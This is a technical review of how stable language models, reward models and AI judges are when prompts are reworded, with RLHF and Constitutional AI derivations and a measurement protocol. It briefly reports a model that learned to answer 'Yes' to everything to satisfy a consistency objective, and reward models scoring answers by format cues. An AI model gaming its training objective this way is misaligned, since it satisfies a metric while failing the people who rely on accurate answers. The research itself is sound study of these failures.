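A model that answers yes to every question has a flip rate of zero. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) first trained a model only to give matching predictions for paraphrased questions about medical images. The model learned to answer "Yes" every time, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%.

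Researchers can fix this by adding a control whose meaning really changes. For the ibuprofen question, the control could replace one glass of wine with two bottles. A good model should give the same answer to all the paraphrases and a different one to the control. The researcher reports both the flip rate under paraphrase and the share of controls that change the answer. The model that always says yes would score zero on both.

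Sadanandan and Behzadan used this kind of control by changing the image rather than the question. On questions about whether a condition was present, MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. At least some of the larger model's stability seems to come from answering without relying much on the image. When a plain grey image replaced the X-ray, the larger model kept the same answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. When another patient's X-ray was used, the larger model changed its answer 19.6% of the time and the smaller one 30.8%.

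The paper's wider claim, that there is a trade-off between stability and attention to the image, is less secure. A third model, CheXagent, flipped its answers most often but did not depend on the image the most. Another table lists flip rates per paraphrase of 10.6% for the larger MedGemma model and 6.7% for the smaller, which reverses their order.

A control should change the text about as much as the paraphrases do. Otherwise, differences in the model's answers might come from the size of the edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) used a language model to rewrite each paraphrase, up to 50 times, until the paraphrase changed nearly the same proportion of tokens as the edit being tested. One very small paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

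The two figures also call for different statistical tests. A difference test might find no significant difference between paraphrases because there is too little data. *GENIE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring how novel stories are, used an ordinary difference test for edits to the plot or setting, but an *equivalence test* for paraphrases. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports both how much a model's score for an image and its caption changes when the caption is paraphrased, and how often the model scores the true caption above a contradictory one.

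These controls do not remove the effect of *decisiveness*, which is how strongly a model favours one answer over the alternatives. Suppose a rewording lowers the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 1 in two models. If the first model's original lead for "yes" is 0.5, its probability of answering "yes" falls from 62% to 38%, and its majority answer changes. If the second model's lead is 5, its probability falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%, so it looks consistent even though its scores changed by the same amount. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that small numerical errors in computing matter least when token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Where a developer makes token probabilities available, researchers should record the change in scores as well as the flips.

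### A minimum protocol

The number of requests limits what a study can detect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested models on ten pairs of paraphrases, and all scored between 90% and 100%. With ten pairs, the 95% confidence intervals were about ±20 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a very stable model from a moderately stable one. With 300 requests and one comparison for each, an observed flip rate of 10% has an interval of about ±3.4 points. Extra samples of the same requests cannot replace additional requests, because answers to one request tend to resemble each other.

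Comparisons between wordings or models are more precise when both are tested on the same cases. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken-style instructions, started both arms of every comparison from the same initial states. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling matched pairs and used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ.

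In a comparison of preference training with self-critique training, a difference in flip rates could come from the models' decisiveness, formatting habits or readiness to refuse, even if they share a starting model and training prompts. A reasonable minimum would be:

1. Choose a few hundred requests, and decide before looking at any answers what counts as a decision, a refusal and an unclear answer.
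2. Write at least five paraphrases of each request, and have people check that the correct answer stays the same. Analyse framing changes and reordered options separately.
3. Add a version of each request whose changed meaning calls for a different answer, with an edit of about the same size as the paraphrases.
4. Send every version, including the original, about ten times at the temperature that users normally get. Mix the order, so that changes in server load affect all versions alike. If the budget is tight, cut the samples before the wordings, but keep at least two samples of each.
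5. Score the decision separately from the format, without showing the scorer which wording produced the answer, and check a random selection by hand.
6. Report the within-prompt and between-paraphrase variance, the flip rate next to its retest baseline, kappa, the share of each answer, accuracy where there is a correct answer, and how often the answer changed when the meaning did.
7. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole requests, with all their paraphrases and repeats, and compare models only on requests that both received.

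## Theoretical reasons why the two methods could differ in stability

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both have objectives that are sums over single prompts, so neither objective compares a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, call these objectives "pointwise" and argue that the missing comparison underlies several familiar failures of language models, including their sensitivity to paraphrase. If a model approves of ibuprofen after wine under one wording of a question and warns against it under another, each answer adds its own term to the sum, and no term measures the disagreement. This is also true of RLHF, DPO and both stages of Constitutional AI.

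Their alternative is to score answers to related prompts together, using a *consistency function*:

$$\phi(x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big] - 1$$

$R$ is a relation between two prompts, $S$ is a relation between their answers, and the bracket is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails. For paraphrases, $R$ is true when the prompts mean the same and $S$ is true when the answers are equivalent. The function is then $-1$ when paraphrases get different answers, and 0 otherwise. Training would raise the function's average over answers sampled from the model. In the ibuprofen example of the previous section, answers to two wordings matched 53% of the time, so the average is $-0.47$.

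This average also falls when a model is merely random. A model that says yes 70% of the time under every wording is unaffected by wording, yet two of its answers differ 42% of the time. And a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. For this reason Pres and colleagues recommend combining the function with an ordinary training objective. (Later experiments with consistency training use objectives of this general kind.)

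They also classify reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a form of self-consistency, but this means consistency between a model's verdict on an answer and its probability of giving that answer, for one prompt at a time. The classification therefore does not show that Constitutional AI has the consistency across wordings that preference training lacks. If the judge favours a yes under one wording and a warning under another, a model that follows it both times fully satisfies the objective. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that makes a model's stated principles match its behaviour, whereas its comparison runs, which resemble Constitutional AI, score the two separately. Even requiring a match is a weak constraint, since a model can meet it by saying it will refuse everything and then doing so. The researchers added ordinary instruction training to prevent this.

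Pres and colleagues accept that pointwise training can still produce stable answers if the data have enough regularity and coverage and the model is flexible enough to capture that regularity.

### How a change of wording passes through training

The objective for reinforcement learning given earlier has an exact solution, and deriving it shows where sensitivity to wording can enter. For one prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model:

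$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one, which we can call $\pi^*$. The objective becomes

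$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, separately for every prompt.

Now take two answers, $a$ (a warning) and $b$ (a yes). The *log-odds* of $a$ against $b$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is positive when the warning is more likely and negative when the yes is. Write $L(x)$ for the log-odds under the trained model, $L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ for the log-odds under the reference model, and $d(x)=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$ for the gap between the two rewards. In the ratio $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

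$$L(x) = L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \frac{d(x)}{\beta}$$

For a paraphrase $x'$ of the same request, subtracting gives

$$L(x')-L(x) = \big[L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')-L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big] + \frac{d(x')-d(x)}{\beta}$$

The effect of rewording on the trained model is its effect on the reference model plus $1/\beta$ times its effect on the reward gap between answers. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to all the rewards for one wording leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so only the gap matters. The formula also holds for groups of texts, such as all warnings and all yes answers, if the texts within each group earn equal rewards.

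Suppose the reference model gives a warning 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds. Suppose also that the reward for the warning is 0.3 higher than for the yes under both wordings, with $\beta=0.1$. Training then adds 3 to the log-odds under each wording, which raises the warning's probability to 97% and 93%. The model now looks consistent, but the log-odds still differ by 0.81.

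If the reward gap were 0.3 under the first wording and 0.2 under the second, the probabilities would be 97% and 83%, and the shift would be 1.81. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those gaps mean that judges prefer the warning 57% of the time with one wording and 55% with the other. A difference of two percentage points in the judging has done more than the whole of the reference model's own sensitivity, because dividing by $\beta$ multiplied it by ten. Human judges could easily introduce such a difference when a rewording reveals what the user believes. Pres and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences can teach models to side with the user. Raters who like agreement would narrow the gap when a prompt mentions a friend who thinks ibuprofen and wine are fine. (This is a framing change, but a paraphrase may hint at the user's view more faintly.)

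The derivation does not depend on who compared the answers, so it also applies to the reinforcement learning that Bai and colleagues ran. Constitutional AI can alter the effect of wording through fine-tuning on revised answers, which changes the reference model, and through AI comparisons, which change the reward gap. Real training only approaches $\pi^*$, but the same terms influence the model during training.

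Nothing in the objective removes the reference model's share. If judges are indifferent between two answers, the optimum copies the reference model's preference under each wording, whatever it is. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this inheritance as a bias of RLHF and shows that replacing the Kullback-Leibler penalty with another divergence from the same family does not remove it.

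*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* tries to explain why the reference model's answer probabilities shift between wordings at all. A network turns a prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, at every layer. To a first approximation, rewording a prompt cannot change an answer's log-probability by more than the distance between the two wordings' hidden states multiplied by how steeply the log-probability changes with the hidden state. Image classifiers tend to bring members of one class closer together as they process them, but in Llama-3.2-3B the distance between prompts that put the same question in different templates grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. When the researchers forced the hidden states to coincide at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. They conclude that these models have to learn each wording individually. That goes somewhat beyond the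 evidence, since a high upper bound permits a large change without causing one, and a first-order approximation is unreliable at such distances. The largest model they tested also had only four billion parameters. If the explanation is right, though, a good answer learned under one wording may not transfer to another with either training method.

### Two ways of looking steadier

A simple model separates a real loss of sensitivity from mere decisiveness. Suppose that the log-odds between two answers average $m$ over all the wordings of a request, and that each wording moves them up or down by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$. The more likely answer changes when the movement is large enough to carry the log-odds past zero. For a randomly chosen wording, the probability of this is

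$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A flip here means that the more likely answer differs from the one favoured on average. Sampling at ordinary temperatures adds further variation.

| Model | $m$ | $s$ | Flip probability | Share of the favoured answer at $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 16% | 73% |
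| More decisive | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 88% |
| Less sensitive to wording | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 73% |
| Sharpened overall | 2 | 2 | 16% | 88% |

Doubling $m$ and halving $s$ give the same flip rate, so a flip rate alone can't show which of them training has changed. Repeated answers to the same prompt can help, because at an average wording the model with doubled $m$ gives its favoured answer 88% of the time, while the model with halved $s$ still gives it only 73% of the time. Real wording effects are probably less smooth than a normal distribution, as with the "Can you safely" version of the ibuprofen question, but the dependence on margin seems realistic. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an AI judge with unchanged instructions, and its verdict changed on 43% of prompts where an earlier run had been tied, compared with about 5% at the two widest margins.

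A reward gap that is the same under every wording adds to $m$ but does not change $s$. Even a perfect judge, human or AI, would make a model look steadier without making it less sensitive to wording. Training can also make the model less steady for a while. If the reference model favours the wrong answer with $m=-2$ and $s=1$, it flips 2.3% of the time. Training that adds 2 brings $m$ to zero, where the favoured answer depends entirely on wording. Only further training in the same direction makes the model steady again.

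The "sharpened overall" row has a counterpart in research on why trained models repeat themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters favour familiar-sounding text, so that the reward contains a bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for answers the reference model finds likely. Putting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

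where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the reward for actual quality. The researchers checked the bonus on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters still rated the more predictable answer as more helpful on average, and the estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured predictability.

When two answers are equally good, the bonus multiplies their log-odds by $\gamma$ under every wording, which multiplies both $m$ and $s$ by $\gamma$. Suppose that $\gamma=3$ and the reference model gives an answer 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. After training, it gives that answer 77% and 23% of the time. Within-prompt variance has fallen from 0.24 to 0.18, but between-paraphrase variance has risen from 0.01 to 0.07, and the favoured answer still changes with the wording. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five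 times for a joke about coffee tells the same one every time. It might still tell a different joke if someone reworded the request. Loss of variety is therefore poor evidence of stability under paraphrase. It is also uncertain whether the objective itself causes that loss. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward and the reference model, and part of the concentration in a real model may come from limited data or imperfect optimisation.

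### Who expects constitutional training to be steadier

The most direct published argument comes from the legal scholar Caputo (2026). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that one AI reviewer would apply the core meaning of a principle more predictably than many human reviewers, who understand the same words differently and get tired or distracted. Caputo offers this as a claim "one might" make in extending Anthropic's case for AI supervision, and also warns that a reviewer that keeps to the core meaning may miss edge cases that a varied group of people would catch.

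*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states more flatly that critique and revision make a model significantly more robust to adversarial inputs. This robustness is different from stability under paraphrase, since a model that resists most attacks may still change its advice about painkillers when the question is reworded.

Bai and colleagues write that the reinforcement-learning stage of Constitutional AI improves "performance and reliability", but their stated motives were to scale up supervision, reduce evasive answers, make training aims visible, and avoid collecting new human labels when those aims change. They did not argue that the resulting model would answer paraphrased prompts consistently. The case for greater stability therefore rests on three possible mechanisms: cleaner labels, more uniform answers for the model to imitate,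 and reasons that apply however a prompt is worded.

### Cleaner labels

Suppose that careful judges would prefer a warning about ibuprofen to a plain yes 90% of the time, and that 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random. The recorded preference is then

$$0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.10=0.74$$

The reward gap that fits these labels is 1.05, compared with 2.20 for clean ones. Noise therefore removes more than half of what the reward would have added to the margin, and a smaller margin means more flips. But if the error rate is the same for every wording, the gap is also 1.05 for every wording, and the noise adds nothing to $s$. It even shrinks existing differences between wordings. If judges preferred the warning 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under another, the reward gaps would differ by 0.81 without noise and by 0.29 with it.

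This calculation assumes plenty of labels, but in practice a wording may get only one label for a given pair of answers. If two wordings get one label each, the labels conflict 18% of the time without the noise and 38% of the time with it. A reward model that memorised individual labels would treat these conflicts as effects of wording, while one that pooled similar prompts would average most of them away. So the argument from cleaner labels is stronger for small data sets and for reward models that generalise poorly.

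Errors that depend on the wording are more serious, because more data does not average them out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how annotators tend to judge by whichever aspect is salient when they compare answers with both strengths and weaknesses. An annotator might notice a missing warning when the prompt contains the word "dangerous" but overlook it when the prompt contains "safe". Such errors add to $s$. An AI judge does not get tired, but it may react to the same words. Measurements are needed to establish how reliable human and AI judges are in practice.

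Some of the advantage may also come from the written text rather than the AI. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that replacing one-paragraph definitions of harm with detailed ones cut disagreement between AI labellers by a factor of up to 57. Both sets of labels came from language models, so the gain came from the extra detail, which might help human labellers too. The principles Bai and colleagues used in 2022 were a sentence or two long.

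A less noisy judge need not produce a larger margin, because they also limited the AI labels. Capping the reasoning judge's probabilities at 0.8 helped slightly, and the cap of 0.6 that they adopted helped more. The 0.6 cap holds the reward gap to about 0.4, well below the 1.05 from the noisy human labels in the example. It could also improve stability by removing or weakening the effects of wording. If a rewording lowers the judge's confidence in the warning from 95% to 80%, the label is 0.6 both times. If the rewording reverses the verdict, the label still changes, but only from 0.6 to 0.4.

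### More uniform answers to imitate

InstructGPT's supervised stage used answers from many different people, whereas in Constitutional AI a single assistant wrote and revised all the answers to harmful prompts. A model that imitates one writer might well answer more uniformly.

Suppose that 70% of human writers would warn about ibuprofen and 30% would reassure the user, however the question is worded. Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the model reproduces this split. The model's answers then vary from one try to the next, but between-paraphrase variance is zero because the split is the same under every wording. Training on a single writer who always warned would remove the within-prompt variance as well. As with cleaner labels, this would mainly make the model more decisive, though a larger margin between the two answers would also protect it against any sensitivity to wording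 that remains from pretraining.

Bai and colleagues, however, wanted diverse behaviour, because reinforcement learning needs varied answers to choose from. They expected a longer list of principles to increase diversity, but did not measure whether it did. Models that had trained for too long did become more uniform, and included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their replies to most harmful prompts. A measure based on embedding similarity would probably count these phrases as consistency, even if the rest of the reply changed.

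### Reasons that carry over

Of the three mechanisms, only this one would clearly reduce $s$ itself. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing the word "hack" may still help a user who asks how to get onto next door's network without the password. A model that has learned to refuse because breaking into a network invades someone's privacy has a reason that applies to both wordings. If models learn reasons from principles but surface patterns from comparisons, constitutional training should generalise better across wordings.

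*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* provides evidence that models can generalise from a principle. Researchers at Anthropic trained models with feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that the largest ones generalised from it to harmless behaviour. They wanted to know whether one principle could cover many kinds of conduct, such as expressing a desire for power. Covering many wordings of one request is a different kind of generalisation, though there is no obvious reason it should be harder. Drawing on the same research, Caputo adds that a model interprets such a general phrase using its pretraining data, in ways that are hard to predict.

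The 2022 pipeline was not well designed to teach a model reasons for its answers. The fine-tuning data left out the critiques, so it included a reason only if the revised answer stated one, as the answer about wifi did when it mentioned privacy. Bai and colleagues also noticed that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, so the model evidently did not need good reasons to produce good revisions.

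Training that scores each prompt separately does not inherently favor a rule based on why a request is harmful over one based on a keyword. If every harmful prompt about networks contains "hack" and no harmless one does, both rules fit the data equally well. Varied prompts can distinguish the two rules, and the constitutional data set may have been varied enough to do so in many cases. But a developer could use the same prompts for preference training, or have people write answers that include their reasons.

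### What could cancel the advantage

The most obvious objection, that principles were chosen at random, is weaker than it looks. Two wordings of one request had only a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same principle in a given round of revision, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching in all four. But many of the principles were similar, and the draws did not depend on the wording, so like random label errors they would mostly reduce $m$. The variety seemed to help in the judging stage, where Bai and colleagues observed that drawing on all 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle for every label.

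Ambiguous or conflicting principles are a bigger problem, since a prompt's wording can influence how a model resolves them. One principle might favour direct answers to adults and another might favour caution about medicines. The model could then apply the first when a question opens with "Is it safe" and the second when it opens with "Is it dangerous". Human labellers have the same difficulty with "helpful" and "harmless", but writing principles into a constitution does not by itself remove it. Caputo regards vagueness as inherent in guiding future behaviour by principles, because general wording covers more cases but makes its application less predictable. *Self-CTRL* describes a training check for vagueness in which AI jurors with opposed ethical outlooks, such as utilitarian and deontological ones, interpret a model's stated rule to test whether it is precise enough to constrain them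 all.

Perhaps the strongest objection is that the critic shares the model's sensitivity to wording. In the revision stage, the assistant criticises its own answer with the user's original wording still in view. If "Can you safely" makes the assistant more likely to answer yes, the same words may also make it more likely to approve that answer. The AI comparisons come from a different model, but one with similar pretraining. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training hardly changes this preference, so using a pretrained judge, as Bai and colleagues usually did, would probably not help much.

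The cost of such a critic can be worked out from the formulas above. Let the reward gap be a constant $d_0$ plus $\alpha$ times the reference model's log-odds, which gives

$$L(x) = \gamma\,L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\frac{d_0}{\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the reference model has $m=1$ and $s=1$, and $d_0/\beta=1$, training with an independent critic ($\alpha=0$) gives $m=2$, $s=1$ and a flip rate of 2.3%. Training with $\alpha=\beta$ instead gives $m=3$, $s=2$ and a flip rate of 6.7%. At an average wording, this second model gives its favoured answer 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the first, so it looks more reliable on a single prompt even though it flips almost three times as often. Zhang and colleagues found that human raters also favour predictable text, so the objection counts against self-critique only if the model's own judgments follow its sensitivities to wording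 more closely than people's judgments do. That seems likely but is not certain.

### What each argument predicts

A researcher could test these arguments by training pairs of models that differ in one respect, then estimating $m$ and $s$ for each request as the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds across paraphrases. These estimates require token probabilities, or enough repeated answers to approximate them. The predictions below describe what should happen if each mechanism is important.

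| Argument | Change to training | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner labels | Flip 20% of the labels at random | $m$ moves towards the reference model's value. $s$ rises only if labels are scarce |
| More uniform answers | Replace many writers with one, human or AI | Within-prompt variance falls, with little change in $s$ |
| Reasons that carry over | Add the reasons to the training answers, keeping the decisions the same | $s$ falls, even for wordings unlike those in training, and the model still changes its answer when the facts change |
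| Random principles | Use one principle for every prompt | $m$ rises and $s$ stays about the same |
| Ambiguous or conflicting principles | Define terms and rank the principles | Flips decrease mainly on requests where two principles favour different answers |
| A critic with the same sensitivities | Use a critic from an unrelated model family | $s$ falls, most of all on rewordings that used to change both the answer and the critic's verdict |

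## Tests of the feedback itself: human raters, reward models and AI judges

Rewording a prompt has the largest effect on a trained model when it also changes the gap between the rewards for two answers. That gap comes from a human or AI judge and usually reaches the chat model through a reward model. Researchers have tested how stable human raters, reward models and AI judges are under rewording. Some reworded the prompt and the answers together, while most studies of AI judges reworded only the judge's instructions.

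### Human raters

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, but people also change their own choices when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers left the slight preferences out of their later tests.

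If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $q$ each time, two of their judgements on the same comparison match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, so a match rate of 68% implies $q=0.8$. One label in five would then go against the rater's usual choice, the error rate assumed in the earlier example about noisy labels. But the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least ten points, and preferences about personalisation may be less stable than most.

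*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats such disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, which enough labels will average out. That works if the errors are unrelated to the prompt's wording, but some evidence suggests they are related. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that, in two sets of human ratings (PRISM and PluriHarms), the typical annotator scored similar prompts inconsistently, so a few careless people can't explain the problem. Similar prompts are not paraphrases, however, and a direct test would show the same people the same two answers under a reworded prompt. Such tests of human raters appear to be rare.

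### Reward models under rewording

RLHF and Constitutional AI both rely on a reward model, so an unstable one is a problem for both.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers a higher score. They altered its prompts and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, and tested ten leading reward models. The results for one of them, Skywork's model with eight billion parameters, show how much the type of change matters:

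| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Put quotation marks around the prompt and answers | 91% | 92% |
| Replace letters with neighbours on the keyboard | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the formats of the final answers to mathematics problems | 95% | 73% |
| Add "# bad" to each line of the better code and "# good" to the worse | 93% | 22% |

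Random guessing would give 50%. The drop for mathematics occurs because a reward model can do well on RewardBench's mathematics problems by looking at the format. The correct solution always puts its result in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. The misleading code comments are closer to an attack than to anything a user would write.

The paraphrase result is more relevant here. Accuracy fell by 16 points, so the reward model must have reversed its ranking on at least 16% of pairs, and probably on more, because any reversals from wrong to right would have offset some of those from right to wrong. But the test does not isolate the effect of the prompt's wording, because a language model also rewrote both answers. This may have removed a difference in style that had made one answer better. Wu and colleagues also checked only a small number of the paraphrases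 by hand.

They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If $s$ is the human score for answer $y$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of that answer, training minimises the average of

$$\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10. They also tried paraphrasing prompts, but this worked less well in early experiments.

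On ordinary chat, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the loss from paraphrasing alone fell from 5.0 to 1.4. Most of the changes were unlike anything in the extra training data, so the benefit extended beyond the kinds of changes the model was trained on. The extra training was much less successful elsewhere. On harder chat questions, the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 points to 6.4, and on reasoning questions it rose slightly. On safety questions, that loss fell from 11.8 points to 3.9, but the model with extra training was less accurate than the standard one on both the original questions (78.9% against 84.6%) and the altered ones (73.1% against 75.3%).

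Wu and colleagues also used the repaired reward model to align a chat model. In one method, the chat model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model chose the best. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on answers chosen this way. Answers obtained with the repaired reward model beat those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, judged the answers only on quality, so it remains unknown whether the aligned models also gave steadier answers to reworded prompts.

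### Reward models that overlook the question

A reward model that ignored the prompt would give a response the same score however the prompt was worded. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this weakness with a benchmark called Contrast Instructions, which pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. For the RAM question, the reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory". It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher for the RAM question than for the ROM question.

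Reward models based on LLaMA-7B passed the first test 53.6% of the time and the second 49.4% of the time, both close to chance. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, scored about 82% on both. The second test is a little unfair to the models because it compares scores across prompts, and standard training doesn't put those scores on a common scale. The first test doesn't have this problem. The same models ranked ordinary pairs of answers correctly 75.6% of the time, so they had apparently learned what good answers look like but not how to check whether an answer fits the question.

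The weakness affected the chatbots trained on these scores. Shen and colleagues trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model also trained on contrasting pairs. On 500 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, human raters preferred the second chatbot 42.2% of the time and the first 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The second chatbot averaged 57.8% for usefulness and the first 50.9%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed. This is good evidence that a reward model's inconsistency can make a chatbot worse. As in reWordBench, the comparison measured quality, and the researchers did not reword the chatbots' prompts.

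### AI judges with reworded instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 AI judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged as a baseline. Rewording reduced agreement relative to this baseline by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 when they judged whether a statement was true, by 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages.

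More than half of the large effect on coherence came from the five-point scale, on which most disagreements were by a single point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Choosing between two responses is the closest of these tasks to how Constitutional AI gets its labels. After allowing for similarities among models from the same company, the researchers could not establish that the loss on this task exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered important. They did not have people check whether the paired instructions meant the same thing.

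The wording of instructions also affects human raters. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among annotators, measured by kappa, from 0.81 to 0.72. They also gave the same reworded instructions to ten annotators and five language models. Agreement among the annotators was 0.80 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. For the models it was 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same, but the paper gives the average under rewording as 0.40 in one place and 0.24 in another. The human figure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so if the models' figures are ordinary kappas, the gap between annotators and models under rewording is smaller than it looks.

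Consistency also depended heavily on the task here. Averaged over the five models, kappa was 0.69 for judging whether the evidence supported an answer, 0.47 for whether an answer was correct, and 0.28 for rating the overall quality of an open-ended response on a ten-point scale. The models ran at almost zero temperature for these tests. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39 even with unchanged instructions, so sampling can reduce consistency about as much as rewording does. Bai and colleagues avoided much of this noise by using the judge's probabilities as labels.

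For judges who apply written rules, the most careful test comes from Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent had done, together with a safety policy, and decided whether the behaviour was safe. The researchers reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that every rewrite preserved six aspects of its meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and how strongly it prohibited things. They then subtracted each judge's retest baseline from its flip rate:

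| Judge | Retest baseline | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Rearranging the policy's syntax had the largest effect of any one kind of rewrite, 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 (9.1 points) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.4 points). Rewording had no effect beyond ordinary noise on GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model. One model is not enough to show that stronger judges are more consistent, and the ranking of the smaller judges changed under a second policy.

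The judges tested by Weng and colleagues follow the meaning of the policy, with some error. Making the policy more lenient changed at least 32% of verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe, while rewrites that kept its meaning added at most 7.6 points on average. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to both kinds of change with "comparable strength".

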